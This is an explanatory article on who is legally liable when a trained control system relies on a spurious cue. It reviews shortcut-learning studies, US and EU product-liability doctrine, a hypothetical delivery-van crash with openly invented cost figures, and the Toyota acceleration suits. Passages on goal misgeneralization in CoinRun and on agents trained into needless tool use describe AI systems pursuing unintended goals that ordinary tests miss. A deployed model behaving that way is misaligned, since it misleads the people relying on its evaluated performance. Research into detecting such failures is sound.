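# Who is legally liable when a trained control system relies on a spurious cue

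## Spurious cues in trained systems and the law of defective products

Software that learns from examples can rely on a signal that merely accompanied the right answer in its training data. If the software steers a car or reads medical scans, people can get hurt when the signal no longer predicts the right answer. Tort law, the part of private law that makes one party compensate another for harm, determines who pays. Most of the relevant rules are in product liability law, which covers injuries from defective goods. In the United States, these rules are mainly state law. In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

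A pneumonia detector illustrates the technical problem. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two hospitals. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2 percent of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at the clinical center of the National Institutes of Health. Any feature of an image that identified the hospital therefore helped predict the label. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861. AUC measures how well a system ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The trained network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

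That drop alone does not show what went wrong, since hospitals differ in many ways and the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases. In a more informative experiment, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who saw only the Mount Sinai and NIH scores would have picked the network that did worse in Indiana.

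The hospital's imprint on the image is a spurious cue, meaning a signal that accompanied the right answer in the training data but does not make it right, and so misleads when the two no longer occur together. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on such a cue. The pneumonia network only classified images, whereas a learned controller is software that acts (it steers, brakes or triggers something) by a rule fitted to data. Older software follows a rule that programmers wrote line by line.

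Statisticians call any correlation that is not causal "spurious," so a spurious cue can still be useful. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which predict each other fairly well because both depend on the moon, though neither causes the other. A control system that relies on a spurious cue can likewise work for years without hurting anyone. The question of liability arises when the correlation no longer holds and someone is injured as a result.

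Some misleading signals are engineered proxies, which are stand-ins that engineers chose rather than cues the system learned. For example, a car may judge whether its driver is paying attention by measuring the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. A proxy can fail in much the same way as a spurious cue, but somebody decided to use it and could have written down why. Several of the lawsuits that bear on learned shortcuts concern proxies or ordinary code, and so apply to them only by analogy.

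### Why ordinary testing misses a shortcut

Developers usually shuffle their data, train the system on one part and test it on the rest. The test examples are new to the system, but they contain the same coincidences as the training examples. For example, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues describe a small network they trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions.

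A system that sorted by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would have passed the ordinary test, so the test score could not have shown which rule it used. More data of the same kind does not solve this, because large collections also contain systematic coincidences, as Geirhos and colleagues stress. They recommend tests on data that differ systematically from the training set, but somebody has to think of the right difference. At Mount Sinai, two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one department's images were archived with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through images by hand, although a network could already identify the department every time.

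Even a developer who knows that a shortcut exists may not know what the cue is. In the pneumonia study, the researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital and found that it used the metal token technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. Nobody showed that the pneumonia network used the token, though people often retell the study that way, as Bell and Wang roughly do. Removing the token would not have hidden the hospital either, since most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify where it came from. A claimant who must explain to a court what a system was reacting to faces the same difficulty.

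Newer systems still learn shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents, which answer questions with the help of tools such as web search, on a mixture of factual and mathematical questions, and attached an irrelevant tag to all the factual ones. When they later added the tag to school mathematics problems, the share of problems on which the agents searched the web needlessly rose from 0.9 to 40.1 percent. Accuracy fell only from 84.4 to 83.0 percent, so a developer who graded only the final answers would probably have missed the problem. The set-up is artificial, and the effect appeared only for a tool that the agent had learned to use well. That second limit offers little reassurance, because developers train agents to use their tools well. A penalty for unnecessary searches during training removed almost all of the effect.

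Medical imaging offers a more realistic example, though the cause is less certain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal et al., 2026) examines a model trained on both images and medical text. The model detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.839, but its confidence rose in a pattern consistent with reliance on chest drains. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a system that relies on them detects patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. The evidence is suggestive at best. Of five images that the researchers checked by eye, three had the wrong label for whether a drain was present.

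A human check does not reliably fill the gap either. Vendors and guidelines often propose heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output, to help doctors notice when a system has relied on the wrong region. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this idea with classifiers trained on NIH images. At Stanford, one classifier flagged only 0.8 percent of the patients with fluid in the lungs, down from 42.4 percent at NIH, although it still ranked patients well. Its alarm threshold had transferred badly, which does not necessarily mean that it relied on a spurious cue. Combining the model's confidence with a measure of how much the heatmap concentrated on the chest improved error detection by at most 0.011, on a scale like that of the AUC. It would therefore be rash to assume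 that a doctor with a heatmap could have caught the mistake.

### What an injured person must prove

In either legal system, an injured person who sues (the claimant) must show that the product was defective or the defendant was careless, and that this caused damage. Damage in this field usually means bodily injury or harm to property.

In a negligence claim, the defendant pays because it failed to take reasonable care. The legal publication Lawfare says a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays even if it took all reasonable care. The claimant still has to prove the defect, so the maker is not liable for every accident involving its product.

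In the United States, product liability is Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* territory only in the sense that Congress's research arm summarises it; the law itself varies from state to state. The nearest thing to a common text is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of the law by a private body of judges, professors and practitioners. It binds no court, though many courts borrow from it. It recognises three kinds of defect:

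- A manufacturing defect is a departure of one unit from the intended design, whatever care the maker took. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass.
- A design defect is a danger in the plan itself, which every unit shares. A later overview from the Congressional Research Service calls this the most common claim against manufacturers.
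- Failure to warn means that the maker left out or understated a risk that it knew or should have known.

Lawyers disagree about where a learned shortcut belongs, since every copy of the software contains it and yet no engineer planned it.

Courts judge designs by two main tests. The consumer-expectations test asks whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It dates from the previous Restatement, of 1965, when most cases involved things like exploding bottles. The risk-utility test asks whether a safer feasible design was worth its cost, and Sharkey reports that a majority of courts now use some form of it for design claims. This brings design cases close to negligence, because the argument is about whether the maker's choices were reasonable. The current Restatement also requires the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, a safer one that the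 maker could and should have used. Sharkey says that few states have adopted this requirement, though other scholars count the states differently. The requirement matters when a network has relied on a spurious cue, because the claimant may have to show what a better-trained network would have looked like.

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The injured person's own expectations do not decide what people are entitled to expect. The same test applies to defects in manufacturing, design and instructions.

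These rules apply only to products. A car is clearly a product, including its software. The Directive also counts software itself as a product, but American courts disagree about whether intangible things are products. Sharkey contrasts rulings by two California courts on claims about social media platforms. A state court refused to treat the platforms as products, while a federal court allowed claims about particular features to proceed. She proposes that courts ask whether the maker distributes the same thing on a mass scale and so exposes many people to the same risk. Widely sold software that relies on a shortcut would easily meet that test.

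In American law, causation has two parts, but-for cause and proximate cause. A but-for cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened. If a car would have struck the pedestrian even with a flawless controller, the shortcut was not a but-for cause of the injury, even if it looks alarming in laboratory tests. Proximate cause limits which consequences a wrongdoer must pay for, and it often depends on what was foreseeable. If a car brakes hard for no reason, the braking may be the proximate cause of a collision behind it, but hardly of a witness to that collision losing a job after arriving late for work.

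### Who might have to pay

The maker of the finished product is the obvious defendant, but a component supplier, such as the company that sold it a camera system or a trained model, may also be one. Sharkey cites California's highest court for the view that the reasons for strict liability also apply to component suppliers, and she argues that the developer of a general-purpose AI model could be liable in the same way. A third possible defendant is the deployer, which puts the system to use, such as a hospital or a taxi company. If the deployer did not make the system, a claim against it will usually be about carelessness in choosing, setting up or monitoring the system.

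People near the machine may also share responsibility. A human supervisor, such as a test driver or a doctor who signs off a diagnosis, may have had the last chance to prevent the harm. The user may be the person who got hurt, and many American states then apply comparative fault, dividing the damages by each party's share of responsibility. A public authority may also be involved, such as an agency that failed to repair a crash barrier. One injury can easily involve four of these parties.

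Sharkey advises courts to look for the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could most readily have prevented the accident. When a system relies on a shortcut, that party will often be the maker, who chose the training data and could have run tests on different data. But it will not always be the maker, because a hospital knows its own scanners better than any vendor does. A maker that looks for shortcuts and finds one also creates evidence of what it knew, and Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the prospect of lawsuits can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks.

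There is little precedent, and no known judgment deals with a learned shortcut as such. In 2024, the American Law Institute began *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project on physical harm from AI. Mark Geistfeld, the professor in charge, said then that there was not enough case law to restate. Ramakrishnan reports that courts have since begun handling the first large batch of tort suits over general-purpose models.

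### The questions in the nine cases

What exists instead is a set of neighbouring cases, each of which tests one part of the law.

- In an experiment, a driving network learned to brake when the brake light on the dashboard was lit. Is a shortcut like that a design defect?
- Toyota faced lawsuits over cars that accelerated without the driver's intent. Programmers had written the throttle software by hand, and the issue is how a claimant can prove cause when nobody can find the fault.
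- An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The crash tests how responsibility divides between a developer and the person it hired to watch the system.
- The driver of a Tesla died at Mountain View, California, the same year. His own conduct comes into the reckoning, along with the roles of the maker, a supplier and the road authority.
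- *Benavides v. Tesla* went to a jury. It tests design and warnings together, and what a maker gains by pointing to the state of the art, the knowledge and feasible designs of the time.
- Waymo's driverless cars hit a towed pickup truck in 2023. With no driver to share the blame, what does a company owe the public once it learns of a fault after release?
- Skin-cancer software can mistake a surgeon's ink marks for a sign of disease. This is the test of failure to warn, of the doctor's part in the error, and of software sold without any machine around it.
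- A German case about airbags and an English one about infected blood involved no trained software at all. They test the development-risk defence, under which a European maker escapes liability if the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect.
- The last case is the 2024 Directive itself, applied to a single crash. It tests how far a rebuttable presumption, a fact that the court takes as proved unless the other side disproves it, can help a claimant who cannot see inside the system.

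## The brake-light example: is a learned shortcut a design defect?

One way to teach a network to drive is to train it to reproduce the recorded actions of human drivers. This is called imitation learning, and the rule the network learns for turning observations into actions is called a policy. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Two identical networks learn from the same recordings. One sees the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, while the other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked out. Both reproduce the recordings well, but only the network without the dashboard view drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake only when the brake light is on.

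A driver who brakes keeps the pedal down for a while, so the brake light is already on in nearly every recorded frame that shows braking. The rule "brake if the light is on" is therefore almost always right in the recordings. It fails when braking has to begin, because the light is still off. In the recordings, a human driver started the braking. Once the network drives, no one does, so the light stays off and the car does not brake.

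De Haan and colleagues offered this as an illustration and did not train such a car. They ran their experiments on MountainCar, a toy task in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and three Atari games. In each, they trained two policies on the same demonstrations, but only one saw the previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both kinds of policy predicted the expert's moves in unseen demonstrations with almost no errors. When the policies had to perform the tasks themselves, those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never managed it. In Pong, the policy that saw the number predicted the expert's moves better but played worse.

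A developer could miss this because a spurious cue can look more useful than a real cause. In MountainCar, the previous action was the spurious cue, and it carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action. The two variables the expert relied on carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits. The researchers also showed that a standard method for inferring causes from recorded data fails here. To find the real causes, somebody has to intervene, for example by switching the light on and seeing whether the driver brakes.

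The paper's driving figures come from earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy given the car's own recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when driving, it covered about half the distance (144.92 against 268.95) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The collision counts varied widely, so the difference in collisions is uncertain.

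To fix this problem, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then searched for the subset that performed best. They searched either by letting different versions act and adding up the rewards, or by asking the expert what to do where the versions disagreed most. The first method picked out the right inputs in MountainCar and Hopper after tens of trial runs. In Pong and one other Atari game, it made the policy perform as well as a comparable one that had never seen the number. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games. The researchers acknowledge that they tested the fix only in simple artificial settings. For a car, trial runs would include versions that do not brake, so a maker would need a simulator or a closed track.

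### Later evidence from games, robots and driving

Shortcuts also arise when a system learns by trial and error instead of copying people. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding them for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles competently on the way. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

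Success rates can hide such a failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels where the coin could be anywhere. That is only slightly more than the 55.50 percent for a baseline agent, which was used to estimate how often an agent picks up the coin merely in passing.

The amount of variety needed in training depends on the task, so a claimant can't assume that the 2 percent figure, which makes the remedy look almost free, applies to a different one. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a piece of cheese within one corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an intermediate result in CoinRun, where spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

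Real robots have the same problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position. The arm learned to choose the task by the camera position and ignore the plain-language instruction. When the researchers swapped the camera positions, it succeeded only 20 percent of the time. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, success rose to 75 percent, and human raters' score for reliance on the shortcut fell from 0.6 to 0. More varied training data can also make the problem worse. In a simulated version, increasing the camera positions from two to ten, with none shared between tasks, reduced success on unfamiliar pairings of task and position to zero.

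The closest real analogue to the brake-light example is NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-1.5. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested it in simulated scenes where the car ahead stopped. In 24 of these scenes, the model had to brake to avoid a collision. It slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with runs in which the other car kept driving, and it hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24. The planned forward motion depended mainly on the car's own recent speed. Removing the record of that speed changed the plan roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Poor vision was not the cause, since in a separate set of simulated scenes a simple decoder could tell from the model's internal image data whether an obstacle was present, with an AUC of 0.998.

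A car that has been moving should usually keep moving, so recent speed predicts the right action in most recorded driving. That prediction fails when something blocks the road, and Cercola and colleagues point out that recordings contain very few such moments because human drivers avoid them. They also found that correcting the planned path, without retraining, cut the collisions from 13 to zero. However, the correction was given the obstacle's exact position, which a real car would have to measure, and every hazard in the study was simulated.

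Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested whether driving policies respond to a cue that should matter. They erased a pedestrian near the car's path from real street images and compared the plans that six publicly released policies made with and without the person. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of them. Seeing the pedestrian produced genuine avoidance in 15 of those cases, or 1.9 percent. Making the image look like night shifted every policy's plan more than erasing the pedestrian did. These figures are alarming, but they describe single plans, and a real car can look again a moment later. The recorded car was also stationary in most scenes, so the researchers had to give the policies invented speeds.

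Ordinary test scores would not have shown any of this. Many compare the planned path with the one the human driver took. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites a finding that removing the camera input leaves such scores almost unchanged. A driving agent in *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) planned about as well when researchers corrupted its images, swapped them for contradictory ones or removed them. Low error on recorded driving is therefore rather weak evidence for a maker defending its product.

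### A delivery van that does not brake

Suppose a company sells delivery vans with a learned controller. The maker trained it on recordings of human drivers, and the camera picture included the dashboard brake light. A van that never started braking would fail its first road test, so suppose this one brakes properly for red lights and slowing traffic, which appear thousands of times in the recordings. Children stepping out from between parked cars appear only a handful of times, and in that situation the controller relies on the dashboard brake light.

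A child steps into the road, far enough ahead for the van to stop. The brake light is off, so the van does not start braking, and it hits and seriously injures her. The brakes work properly, every van of the model runs the same software, and the maker's tests on recorded driving showed very few errors. Suppose also that her lawyers can prove that the shortcut caused the crash, which is hard to do, as Toyota's acceleration cases show.

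### Design defect, manufacturing defect or malfunction?

Whether the shortcut counts as a manufacturing defect or a design defect matters because the maker would have to pay for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, whereas a design claim would depend mostly on whether the maker's choices were reasonable.

Design is the natural starting point. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, writes that under current law errors arising from the inherent imperfection of AI systems typically count as design defects. The van's shortcut fits this category well because every unit has it and it follows from design decisions about where to point the camera, which recordings to use, how to train and what to test. Courts readily treat the placement of a fuel tank as a design choice, even though no engineer decides that the tank should rupture. The shortcut can likewise be a design defect without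 any engineer having decided that the van should brake only when its light was on.

The current Restatement limits design claims to "foreseeable risks of harm," but the van's maker would have a weak argument if it claimed that nobody could have foreseen this particular rule. The brake-light example has been in print since 2019, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes such failures as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. Herbosch adds that in negligence law only the category of harm must be foreseeable, and a driving system hitting a pedestrian is foreseeable. But he also says the victim of a crash may have to show that the developer could reasonably have anticipated and tested for that scenario. A child stepping out between parked cars is among the most obvious scenarios to test. The child's case would be much harder if the shortcut had caused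 errors only when, say, a reflection fell across the dashboard at dusk.

Herbosch would prefer a stricter rule, and proposes that courts treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. His argument depends on what counts as the "product". If the product includes the training process, the data are part of the design. If it is only the finished set of numbers that turns camera images into pedal movements, then training is how the maker produces it, and the data resemble a raw material, so that bad data would be like bad steel. He argues on economic grounds that strict liability would push developers to improve their systems and give better warnings, while a reasonableness test often leaves the loss with the victim. He acknowledges that no established case law treats training data this way.

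The proposal is hard to apply to the van. Each recording correctly showed that the light was on when the driver braked, but the data lacked cases in which the light was on without a need to brake, or off when braking was needed. Herbosch's wording is broad enough to call such data inadequate, but judging adequacy means deciding how much variety a reasonable maker would have collected, which is the design test again.

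A court also cannot compare the van with a sound one, as it could with a cracked bottle, because all the vans are alike. The manufacturing-defect label would fit if the maker's specification had required a contractor to mask the dashboard and the contractor forgot. The finished software would then depart from its intended design in the ordinary sense, and the maker would be liable even if it had chosen and supervised the contractor with great care.

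A third possibility is to say that the van malfunctioned. Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on AI, argued in July 2026 that the current Restatement makes this label far too easy to apply to AI. As he reads it, a malfunction is a departure from what the manufacturer manifestly intended. The manufacturer of an ordinary airbag intends it to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. If it does so and a passenger still gets hurt, the airbag has not malfunctioned. Developers of AI, however, typically state a safety measure as a result to avoid, such as "do not crash." Every crash is then a malfunction, and the developer is strictly liable however well it designed the system. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalises developers for adding safety measures.

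He proposes returning to the 1965 Restatement, which he reads as resting on a kind of warranty. The test would be whether the product performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Adequately warned consumers do not expect a system to eliminate all risk, so some accidents would not count as malfunctions.

On the reading that worries Geistfeld, the van's maker would be liable in this case, and equally liable if a child ran out two metres in front of the bumper, where no vehicle could have stopped. That does seem wrong. But Geistfeld's argument depends on the developers having given the system a safety goal, and the van's developers did not. They trained the controller to match what human drivers did with the pedals, and judged by that objective alone, it did more or less what they asked. A court would have to find the maker's intention in the brochure or the manual. The perfection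 tax therefore falls hardest on systems with an explicit safety objective, and a controller that only imitates people might escape it. This supports Geistfeld's complaint about incentives, but his account of how AI safety measures work does not cover every learned controller.

Under his own test the child would probably win, because people surely expect a self-driving van to brake for a child in plain view, and she would not have to describe a better network. But the test could disadvantage people hit by a vehicle they did not buy, because warnings lower expectations. Herbosch notes that a maker addresses its warnings to the people who use or supervise the system, not to those it may injure. If the maker warned the delivery company that the van can miss pedestrians, the child would never see the warning. Herbosch also doubts that ordinary consumers have definite expectations of a system that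 everyone knows is imperfect.

Her lawyers could plead all three theories. On the law as it stands, they should expect most of the fight to be about design.

### Weighing the safer design against its cost

The risk-utility test resembles the formula for negligence that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, under which a precaution is required if its burden is less than the expected harm it prevents. The burden must include any new dangers the precaution creates.

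A retrained van would brake more readily, sometimes unnecessarily, and a driver following too closely might then run into the back of it. When Cercola and colleagues combined two signals to decide when their correction should switch on, it caught 87 percent of hazards, up from 71 percent with one signal, but it also called for a stop in 18 percent of ordinary scenes, up from 11 percent.

The figures that follow are invented. Suppose retraining the controller costs $5 million and prevents 8 serious injuries, valued at $2 million each, over the life of the fleet. Suppose also that each added rear-end collision costs $100,000.

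| | 40 added collisions | 150 added collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | $5m | $5m |
| Added collisions | $4m | $15m |
| Total cost of the safer design | $9m | $20m |
| Injuries prevented | $16m | $16m |
| Was it worth its cost? | Yes | No |

The two sides balance at 110 added collisions. If the alternative design would add fewer, it passes and the child has a good claim. If it would add more, the maker can argue that the van's existing design was better overall, even though the van failed to stop for her.

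The result depends just as much on how well retraining works. With 40 added collisions, the new design must prevent at least 5 of the 8 injuries to be worth its cost. If it prevents only 4, the benefit is $8 million against a cost of $9 million, and the claim fails. The number of injuries prevented is the hardest figure to establish. The studies of robots and games show that better data can remove a shortcut, reduce it or strengthen it, depending on details that nobody knows until they train and test the new version.

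Fleet size also matters, which may seem unfair. Retraining costs about the same whether the maker has sold a thousand vans or ten thousand. For a fleet one-tenth the size, it would cost $5.4 million and prevent $1.6 million of injuries, so the same shortcut would not be a design defect. An economist might accept that result, but a jury looking at an injured child might not, and in a state that uses the consumer-expectations test, the jury would have a legal basis for resisting it.

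Passing the cost comparison is also not enough to establish a design defect. As Herbosch explains, the lack of the safer design must make the product "not reasonably safe," and courts have no precise test for that. One possible measure is how often human drivers hit children in similar circumstances. Being safer than human drivers in general would help the van's maker, though Herbosch thinks this comparison should not be the only criterion.

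### What counts as a reasonable alternative design

An expert can draw an alternative design for a car's fuel tank, but the alternative to a trained model is a different model, which may not exist yet. Herbosch accepts different training data, different techniques and better provision for human oversight as possible alternatives, and does not rule out a product without AI. The child's lawyers have at least four alternative designs they could propose, and a jury has already heard arguments about alternative designs in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

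The obvious alternative is different training data. The maker could have added recordings in which the brake light was disconnected or came on at random, so that it no longer predicted braking. This is the van's equivalent of moving the coin or filming a third object from both positions, and it would probably cost little. Recording another million miles with a working light would not help, because the light would still predict braking. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* analyses a robot controller that could solve its training problem exactly by copying one of its inputs, a shortcut that no amount of data removes.

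Masking the dashboard in the camera picture, as in the original illustration, looks simpler still and would have cost the maker almost nothing, but a network deprived of one shortcut may find another. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports that a flight controller had been copying the last speed command and, without that input, began to rely on the measured speed instead. With the dashboard masked, the van's network might likewise rely on the van's recent speed, and the tests of Alpamayo-1.5 suggest what could happen then. Withholding the speed as well would not guarantee safety. Cercola and colleagues also tested VaVAM, which receives no explicit speed input, and it collided at the same rate as Alpamayo-1.5 in the same scenes and left the road in most of its runs. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of masking.

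Removing an input can also make driving worse. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports that, on a standard planning benchmark, information about the car's own motion lowered the score of one planner trained by imitation from 61.25 to 54.76 but raised the score of a planner trained by trial and error from 78.79 to 90.38. Whether masking is an improvement therefore depends on how the maker trained the system, so a claimant who proposes it will need test results for the masked version of this van.

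That comparison also points to a different training method as an alternative design. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes a method that takes part of its training signal from what the car perceives, to rely less on the human driver's path. The method did better than earlier systems on a demanding simulated driving test, but it successfully completed only 48.64 percent of the routes. A maker could fairly argue that a method with that record was not ready for public roads. The child's lawyers could answer that the method should be compared with the maker's own van on the same test.

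Adding a sensor avoids having to predict what a retrained network will do. The maker could have fitted a radar to measure the distance to whatever is ahead, and a separate hand-written rule to apply the brakes. The experiment in which collisions fell from 13 to none partly supports this, because it shows that accurate distance information can override a bad plan. But when Cercola and colleagues tried to make their correction switch itself on, it had difficulty telling a stopped car blocking the road from one driving ahead. A radar system with the same difficulty would brake for no reason, causing the kind of rear-end collisions shown in the table. The radar would also add to the cost of every van, whereas retraining is a single expense.

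Finally, the maker could have sold the same van for a narrower area of use, such as motorways and fenced depots, where children do not step out between parked cars. This requires no new technology, so the maker would find it hard to call it infeasible. But the van would lose deliveries, which may be most of its value. Herbosch observes that an alternative without the distinctive advantages of the AI product may not count as a reasonable one. The same objection applies to using human drivers instead. A restriction is more persuasive as a temporary measure, until the maker has tested how the van responds to pedestrians on residential streets. That test would be a modest expense for a company that sells vans, since Yang, Huang and colleagues estimate that checking whether a policy responds to a hazard takes hundreds of images in which a response is really necessary.

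Each of these proposals needs evidence that it would have worked, and the maker has most of what is needed to produce that evidence, including the recordings, the training software and the computers. Unless a court orders the maker to hand over enough to train and test another version, the child's expert may only be able to say that a masked or retrained van would probably have stopped.

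## Toyota's unintended acceleration cases: proving cause when the software fault cannot be found

The injured child's lawyers in the delivery-van example could prove what the controller had relied on, but real claimants may be unable to. Drivers who sued Toyota, alleging that their cars had sped up on their own, could not identify the fault. The accelerator pedal sent an electrical signal to a computer, which set the throttle, the valve that controls how much air reaches the engine and so how much power it produces. Programmers wrote the software by hand, and no part of it learned from data. The cases matter for learned shortcuts because of what two courts accepted as proof in 2013.

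### St. John v. Toyota: a claim without an identified bug

On 15 April 2009, Ida St. John stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign outside a school. By her account, the car shot forward when she took her foot off the brake, and kept gaining speed while she tried to stop it. It crossed the school grounds, struck a tree and hit a brick column at the entrance to the gymnasium. Toyota said she had pressed the wrong pedal. She testified before she died in 2012, and her executor continued the suit.

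Toyota asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim before trial when no reasonable jury could accept it. Judge James Selna (2013), in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, denied the request on the claims for design defect and failure to warn, although none of the claimant's experts could identify a software error that had opened the throttle. He sat in a federal court in California but applied Georgia law.

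The judge first had to decide what the experts could tell a jury. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, federal judges keep out expert opinions that lack a reliable basis. They may ask whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often the method is wrong and whether the field accepts it. They do not decide which side's expert is right. Shaky evidence can still go to the jury, and the other side can challenge it there.

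The most specific theory was the least successful. Carl Muckenhirn, a software expert, had found a path through the code that could move the target throttle angle from idle to 84 degrees. Selna excluded this "full-throttle bug" because nobody had tested it, although Muckenhirn had agreed that it could be tested. The claimant's team had apparently found it too late. Initial expert reports were due on 12 April 2013 and supplements on 6 June, according to an order of the US District Court for the Central District of California in *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc* (2013).

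Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was more successful with a more general argument. A single chip converted the signals from both of the pedal's sensors, so if it failed, two wrong readings could agree and the cross-check between them would miss the error. Koopman had not reproduced such a failure, but Selna accepted that experts need not "test the untestable." Another expert had counted more than 16 million combinations of ways parts of the software might stop running.

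Michael Barr, who led the review of Toyota's code, could explain how corrupted memory might stop a task, one of the small programs that run side by side on the engine computer. But the task he suspected most, known in court as Task X, set the throttle angle, and if it stopped, the throttle would stay where it was. That does not explain why a stationary car would suddenly accelerate, so Selna barred specific testimony about Task X. He also barred Barr and two other experts from saying what had caused the crash, because identifying possible faults does not show that one of them occurred.

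### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

The claimant therefore had a driver's testimony and much expert criticism of the software, but no expert who could connect the two. Selna held that this was enough for a trial. He relied partly on section 3 of the current Restatement on product liability, which lets a jury infer a defect without knowing what it was. The jury may do so only if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from something else, such as bad maintenance or the driver's own mistake.

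The Restatement illustrates the rule with a car that has been driven only 300 miles. The driver feels something crack below the steering column, the wheel spins to the right and the car hits a wall. An expert names four manufacturing and design defects that could have caused this but cannot say which one did, and the driver does not have to prove which it was.

Georgia's courts had already allowed this kind of inference for manufacturing defects. In one case, a tyre blowout had destroyed the material an expert would have needed to examine, and the court thought it untenable to let the maker escape liability for that reason. No Georgia decision had extended the inference to design defects, but Selna predicted that the state's highest court would do so here, because Toyota's software kept no record of its own failures. He reasoned that a clean record would have supported Toyota, but that without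 any record the lack of evidence was "merely inconclusive."

Toyota objected that the claimant's experts could not rule out that St. John had pressed the wrong pedal. Selna answered that this was for the jury to decide, not engineers. If the jurors believed that St. John had not pressed the accelerator, they would have both found a malfunction and ruled out the main competing explanation.

The inference is much weaker when the failure is undisputed but could have several causes. Selna distinguished a Georgia case in which a truck's brakes might have failed because of a defect, a careless repair or an overloaded trailer. A claimant also needs some evidence of how the product could have behaved as alleged. In a suit over a 2008 Kia Optima, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee found no admissible evidence, direct or circumstantial, of how the cruise control could have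 caused unintended acceleration, and the claim failed.

*St. John* is also one trial judge's prediction of what another state's courts would do. Selna acknowledged that a federal decision from Georgia would have defeated St. John's claim if it had bound him. In that case, a parked Ford had caught fire, and the claim failed because the expert would not say that a defect was the probable cause.

### Bookout v. Toyota: what the jury heard

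Later in October 2013, an Oklahoma jury reached a verdict in a case about a crash involving the same model of car. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy strongly critical of Toyota, describes the crash. Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in September 2007 when her 2005 Camry would not slow down. She pulled the parking brake, and the right rear tyre left a 150-foot skid mark, but the car ran down the ramp, crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. A Toyota spokeswoman said in a statement printed by Claims Journal (2013) that there were "no real-world scenarios" in which the company's electronics could cause unintended acceleration.

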